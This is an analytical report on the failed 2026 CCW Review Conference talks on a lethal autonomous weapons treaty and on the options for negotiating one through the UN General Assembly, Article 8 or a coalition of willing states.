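The conference stalled on its first morning over who could speak, a dispute that was several years old. At the opening of the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate complained about "accusatory, politicized statements" by observers in 2022 and 2023, according to the United Nations machine transcript. He argued that the rules of procedure give non-governmental bodies no automatic right to speak. Russia let them speak at that meeting provided they kept to their specialities and accused no state party, and he stressed that this set no precedent.

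The objection also affected the European Union, which attends as an observer. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to raise the objection again and that this could take up a day or more.

Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda on Monday, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document. They also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference. The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons.

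The parties worked on the mandate behind closed doors. What is known of the drafting comes mainly from Løvold, who describes the texts that appeared on the meeting-room screen:

- **Thursday evening.** Square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed, surrounded all the operative parts of the proposal for a protocol by 2028. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
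- **Friday afternoon.** A new text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing IHL and develop further rules "where appropriate".
- **Friday night.** The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without that presumption.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday.** States were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
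- **By 3:30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Thursday's alternative reused the verbs "consider and formulate" from the 2023 mandate, so it would have sent the expert group back to the task it had just finished. The term "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework treaty, and nobody seemed sure how another framework would fit inside it.

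Løvold's account is partisan and rests partly on hallway talk, including the report that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The outcome it describes does match the published decision, which does not contain the word "negotiate".

The sequence also helps to separate the roles of Russia and the United States, which Løvold's headline blames equally. Treaty supporters gave up the protocol while trying to win over both governments. By 2:00 the draft no longer specified whether the instrument would be legally binding, and Løvold names only Russia as still rejecting the draft. Russia therefore appears to have been responsible for the removal of the word "negotiate". But if Russia had accepted the draft, the parties would have opened negotiations on an instrument whose legal status was undecided, and the United States had already said in writing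 that it wanted a non-binding one.

The session closed just before 5 a.m., according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

### What the parties decided

The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, endorses the September elements and gives the expert group a new task. 日本時事新聞, citing the adopted version, reports that the group is to draw up by consensus an instrument that specifies the principles and requirements of IHL for LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether IHL needs codifying and developing.

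The group must then recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. The 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The chair will brief the parties at their meeting of 10 to 12 November 2027, and the group's report is due at their 2028 meeting. The parties also added one full-time post to the small unit that supports the convention.

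Under the 2023 mandate, the group only had to list the possible contents of an instrument and did not have to recommend a legal form. It must now write the instrument and address the question that delegations have avoided since 2018. It has two years to do this, compared with three under the previous mandate.

The group and the parties both still decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block the group from recommending a protocol or, if that failed, block the parties from adopting it.

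### Progress or failure

The outcome can be seen as progress because the group has moved from discussing elements to drafting, with a fixed date for its report. 日本時事新聞 called this a step forward from the earlier mandates. Among the opponents, Russia and the United States kept their veto but did not get everything they wanted, so Løvold's verdict that the two "got what they had sought" is too strong. Russia had said in September that the group should remain "a forum for discussions", and the United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding text.

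On 21 November, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and called the outcome a missed opportunity, but it saw a "strong signal" in the overwhelming majority that had supported negotiations at the conference. Three days later, according to the ICRC (2026), Spoljaric argued at the Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

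Stop Killer Robots (2026) had said in August that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument" would be acceptable. The conference did not agree to this. Van Rooijen said afterwards that the delay puts civilians at risk while armed forces are already deploying the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement".

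In September, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had also urged the parties, in more diplomatic terms, to "seize this opportunity" and move to negotiations on a binding instrument. Measured against that request, the critics have the better case. The new mandate could still lead to a protocol, but only if governments that refused to start negotiating one in 2026 agree to adopt one in 2028. Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

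## Could a treaty be made through the General Assembly or by a smaller group of states?

The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, and a group of willing governments could do so without a vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could block the talks. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out. Since 2023 the Assembly has backed work on LAWS by large majorities, but it has always left the drafting to the CCW.

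### What an Assembly vote can do

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states voting for or against, but important questions of peace and security need two thirds. Every vote on LAWS so far has reached two thirds. All members also sit on the First Committee, which votes on disarmament drafts in October or November before the full Assembly takes them up. The two totals can differ even when no government has changed its position, because a delegation may miss one of the votes.

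These resolutions are recommendations. The Assembly can use one to request a report or convene a conference, but not to ban a weapon.

The Assembly also has a wider membership than the CCW. At least 65 UN members are not parties to the convention but can take part in the Assembly. The debate there is broader too. In the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), member states express concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Egypt's delegate argued that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

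### The resolutions from 2023 to 2026

The votes below are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152–4–11 (22 December 2023) |
| 79/62 | Open consultations in New York | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) |
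| 80/57 | Work towards completing the expert group's elements | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) |
| Draft L.37 | A move to negotiations in the CCW | 163–5–9 (29 October 2026) | No result available by 5 December 2026 |

In resolution 78/241, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather the views of states, international organisations and civil society, as summarised in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In the resulting report, A/79/88 of August 2024, Guterres repeated his 2026 deadline. The report drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). It recorded those positions, including those of states outside the CCW, but was not a draft treaty.

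Resolution 79/62 led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to all UN member and observer states. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that 96 states attended, which is about half the UN's membership and fewer than the number of parties to the CCW. Delegations exchanged views and heard a briefing from In den Bosch on the Geneva talks, but they had no mandate to negotiate.

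In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged "further exchanges" but scheduled none, so the New York consultations had no official follow-up. Austria and 30 co-sponsors had submitted the draft. Stop Killer Robots called the resolution modest and said it was "extremely disappointing" that states had not used it to demand a treaty.

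The October 2026 draft went further, urging the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations" on a LAWS instrument (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, the Review Conference declined to do so.

The full Assembly has probably voted on this draft by now. In 2025 it dealt with more than 60 First Committee texts in one day. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 the Assembly had passed a Chinese resolution on international security and peaceful uses. Until the LAWS result is available, the October figure is best compared with earlier committee votes, which shows support rising by seven, from 156 to 163. Comparing it with the 164 plenary votes in December 2025 would wrongly suggest a small loss.

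Plenary totals can rise simply because more delegations vote. In 2024, votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada raised the count in favour from 161 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

### Who changed sides

The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024, then no in 2025 and 2026. The larger reason is probably the change of American government in January 2025. The requests also became more demanding over those years, but that explains only part of the change. Resolution 80/57 mainly asked the expert group to finish work it had already been assigned, and the United States joined the consensus on the elements nine months after voting against the resolution.

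Israel abstained in 2023 and voted no in 2025. North Korea abstained on the first resolution and has opposed the later ones, while Russia and Belarus have voted no every time. Five states, including these four, cast the only no votes in October 2026. Burundi had joined those five in the December 2025 plenary, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

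India voted against the first resolution, but in December 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained. The seven states that abstained then were Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. China abstained again in October 2026, as 日本時事新聞 reports. It has therefore withheld its support without joining the American and Russian opposition.

### What a yes vote committed a state to

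A state that voted yes in October 2026 supported negotiations on "an instrument" within the CCW. It did not promise to accept a binding instrument, to support particular prohibitions or to negotiate anywhere else. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty, which does not amount to endorsing them.

At least 33 of the 163 states that voted yes in October are not among the 130 on the campaign's broadest list of treaty supporters. The vote is good evidence that few governments will openly oppose negotiations, but it does not show that all 163 would support a treaty conference in New York.

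### A conference under Article 8 of the CCW

The CCW itself offers a way to open negotiations without consensus. Panama's delegate suggested exploring it at the September 2026 preparatory meeting, according to the unofficial United Nations transcript, and credited the idea to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the procedure under Article 8:

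1. One or more parties send the UN Secretary-General, who is the convention's depositary, a written proposal to negotiate a protocol.
2. The Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views.
3. If a majority agrees, which currently means 65 of the 128, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference.
4. All states may attend, including those outside the convention.

The threshold looks reachable, since by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But supporters would have to agree explicitly to a conference that Russia opposed, and a government that did not reply would in effect count against it.

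Article 8 gives states a clear way around a veto on starting negotiations, but it is doubtful whether they could use it to adopt a protocol over a veto. It provides for new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and delegates adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that a protocol on LAWS also needs consensus. Supporters could reply that the conference sets its own rules of procedure, but they would have to win that argument before they could vote on a text.

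If the conference produced a text and then stalled, supporters of the text could still take it to the Assembly. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a consensus conference. The Assembly adopted that treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A text on LAWS adopted this way might have to become a separate treaty rather than a CCW protocol.

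### A conference mandated by the General Assembly

To use the General Assembly, supporters would submit a draft resolution setting out the purpose, dates and rules of a negotiating conference. The First Committee and then the full Assembly would have to approve it before negotiations could begin. The conference could adopt a treaty by vote, and the treaty would enter into force once enough states had ratified it. If the sponsors waited for the First Committee's next autumn session, the conference could open in 2028, when the CCW's expert group is due to report.

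The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was made this way, and quickly. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference. States adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. All nine nuclear-armed states and almost all NATO members stayed away from the conference.

None of the nine has joined since. By 10 October 2025 the treaty had 95 signatories and 74 parties, according to the United Nations. The parties include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, five of the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation on LAWS in 2026.

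Supporters of a LAWS treaty would start with five declared opponents, compared with 35 in 2016. However, the 2016 vote was on whether to hold a treaty conference, and the Assembly has not yet voted on holding one for LAWS. If it did, some of the 163 states would probably abstain or vote no.

### A treaty among willing states

Governments can also negotiate without a UN mandate. One government invites the others, those that come agree on an aim and a deadline, and they negotiate a text at a series of conferences under rules they choose. Any state can join the treaty afterwards.

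The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is the closest precedent because it began with a similar failure. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode until a civilian touches them, over a wide area. In November 2006, the CCW's Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited governments to Oslo, where 46 states agreed in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin, and it entered into force in August 2010.

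The convention now has about 110 parties, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine have not joined. Brazil, one of the seven states pressing for a LAWS protocol, has not joined either.

An inspector can recognise and count cluster munitions, which made them easier to deal with than autonomous weapons in that respect. Autonomy may be one software mode of a missile that an operator can also guide by hand. Willing states would have to agree on which systems they were giving up and how others could check that they had done so.

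### Would a second forum split the rules?

Critics of the CCW point out that its parties last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. Belgium's delegate, quoted by Løvold, warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention. The parties have not adopted a mandate, and because they decide by consensus, a single government can block one again in 2028 or any later year.

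The states that want to keep the talks in the CCW want different things from them. According to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, Russia's delegate called discussion in other forums counterproductive but also opposed new rules in the CCW. India warned against "parallel mandates or parallel set of rules". South Korea wanted all the major states in the process and feared that fragmentation would weaken it. South Africa's position is harder for treaty supporters to dismiss, because its delegate wanted a clear negotiating mandate but still cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere.

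Even the states most likely to organise a separate process preferred to work through the CCW in Geneva. Norway, which led the process on cluster munitions, described the CCW as "uniquely well suited" to the subject. Brazil called it the best path but added that the objective "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

The history of cluster munitions gives each side some support. A few months after the Oslo meeting, the United States dropped its objection to negotiating on cluster munitions in the CCW, and in November 2007 the parties told their experts to negotiate a proposal. The outside process had helped to get the word "negotiate" accepted, which Russia refused in 2026. But states also ended up under different rules. In 2011 the United States and other military powers backed a weaker CCW protocol, and about 50 states rejected it because it would have permitted weapons that the 2008 convention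 bans. The powers outside that convention then had no specific treaty limits on cluster munitions.

For LAWS, the danger of a split depends on what the expert group can achieve by 2028. If Russia and the United States might accept meaningful binding rules in Geneva, a rival treaty could do more harm than good. Their positions in November make that unlikely, and without such rules a second forum would do little harm.

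### What a treaty without the military powers could change

Singapore's delegate said in September that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant LAWS capabilities stayed out. The treaty banning nuclear weapons supports this view, since it has not led any nuclear-armed state to give up a warhead. When the Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 encouraging more states to join that treaty, 45 members voted against it.

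The cluster munitions convention has achieved more because many of its parties owned the weapon. They have destroyed well over a million cluster munitions. The convention has also had some effect in countries that have not joined it. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop production, partly because of the stigma and a shrinking market, although the US government had also just held up a sale to Saudi Arabia.

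The effect weakened during the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023 even though many of its allies had banned them. In 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention. Several countries were also preparing to quit the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the largest military powers never joined either.

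Whether the major military powers join matters to states with heavily armed neighbours. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States remained outside a protocol, Japan would accept limits while the weapons around it stayed unregulated. This objection is strongest against a broad ban. A government could more easily accept a ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people, because it could keep its ship defences and other systems that strike missiles or vehicles.

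A smaller treaty could therefore bind European and other producers that joined, restrict their exports, and put pressure on companies that sell to them. It could also contain stronger rules. In September, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway regretted the loss of the language on predictability. They could restore it in a forum that decides by vote, and add the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. But such a treaty would not directly restrain American, Russian or Chinese forces, and the precedents give little reason to expect those governments to comply with it in a war they feared losing.

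### Steps since the Review Conference

By 5 December 2026, two weeks after the conference closed, no government appeared to have submitted an Article 8 proposal or invited others to a separate negotiation. The calls for another forum have come from commentators such as Løvold. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious in an interview with Deen (2026) for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. He thought an equivalent of the Oslo process would depend on whether the CCW's work in 2027 and 2028 produced meaningful results and, if not, on whether the pro-treaty majority had the political will to negotiate elsewhere.
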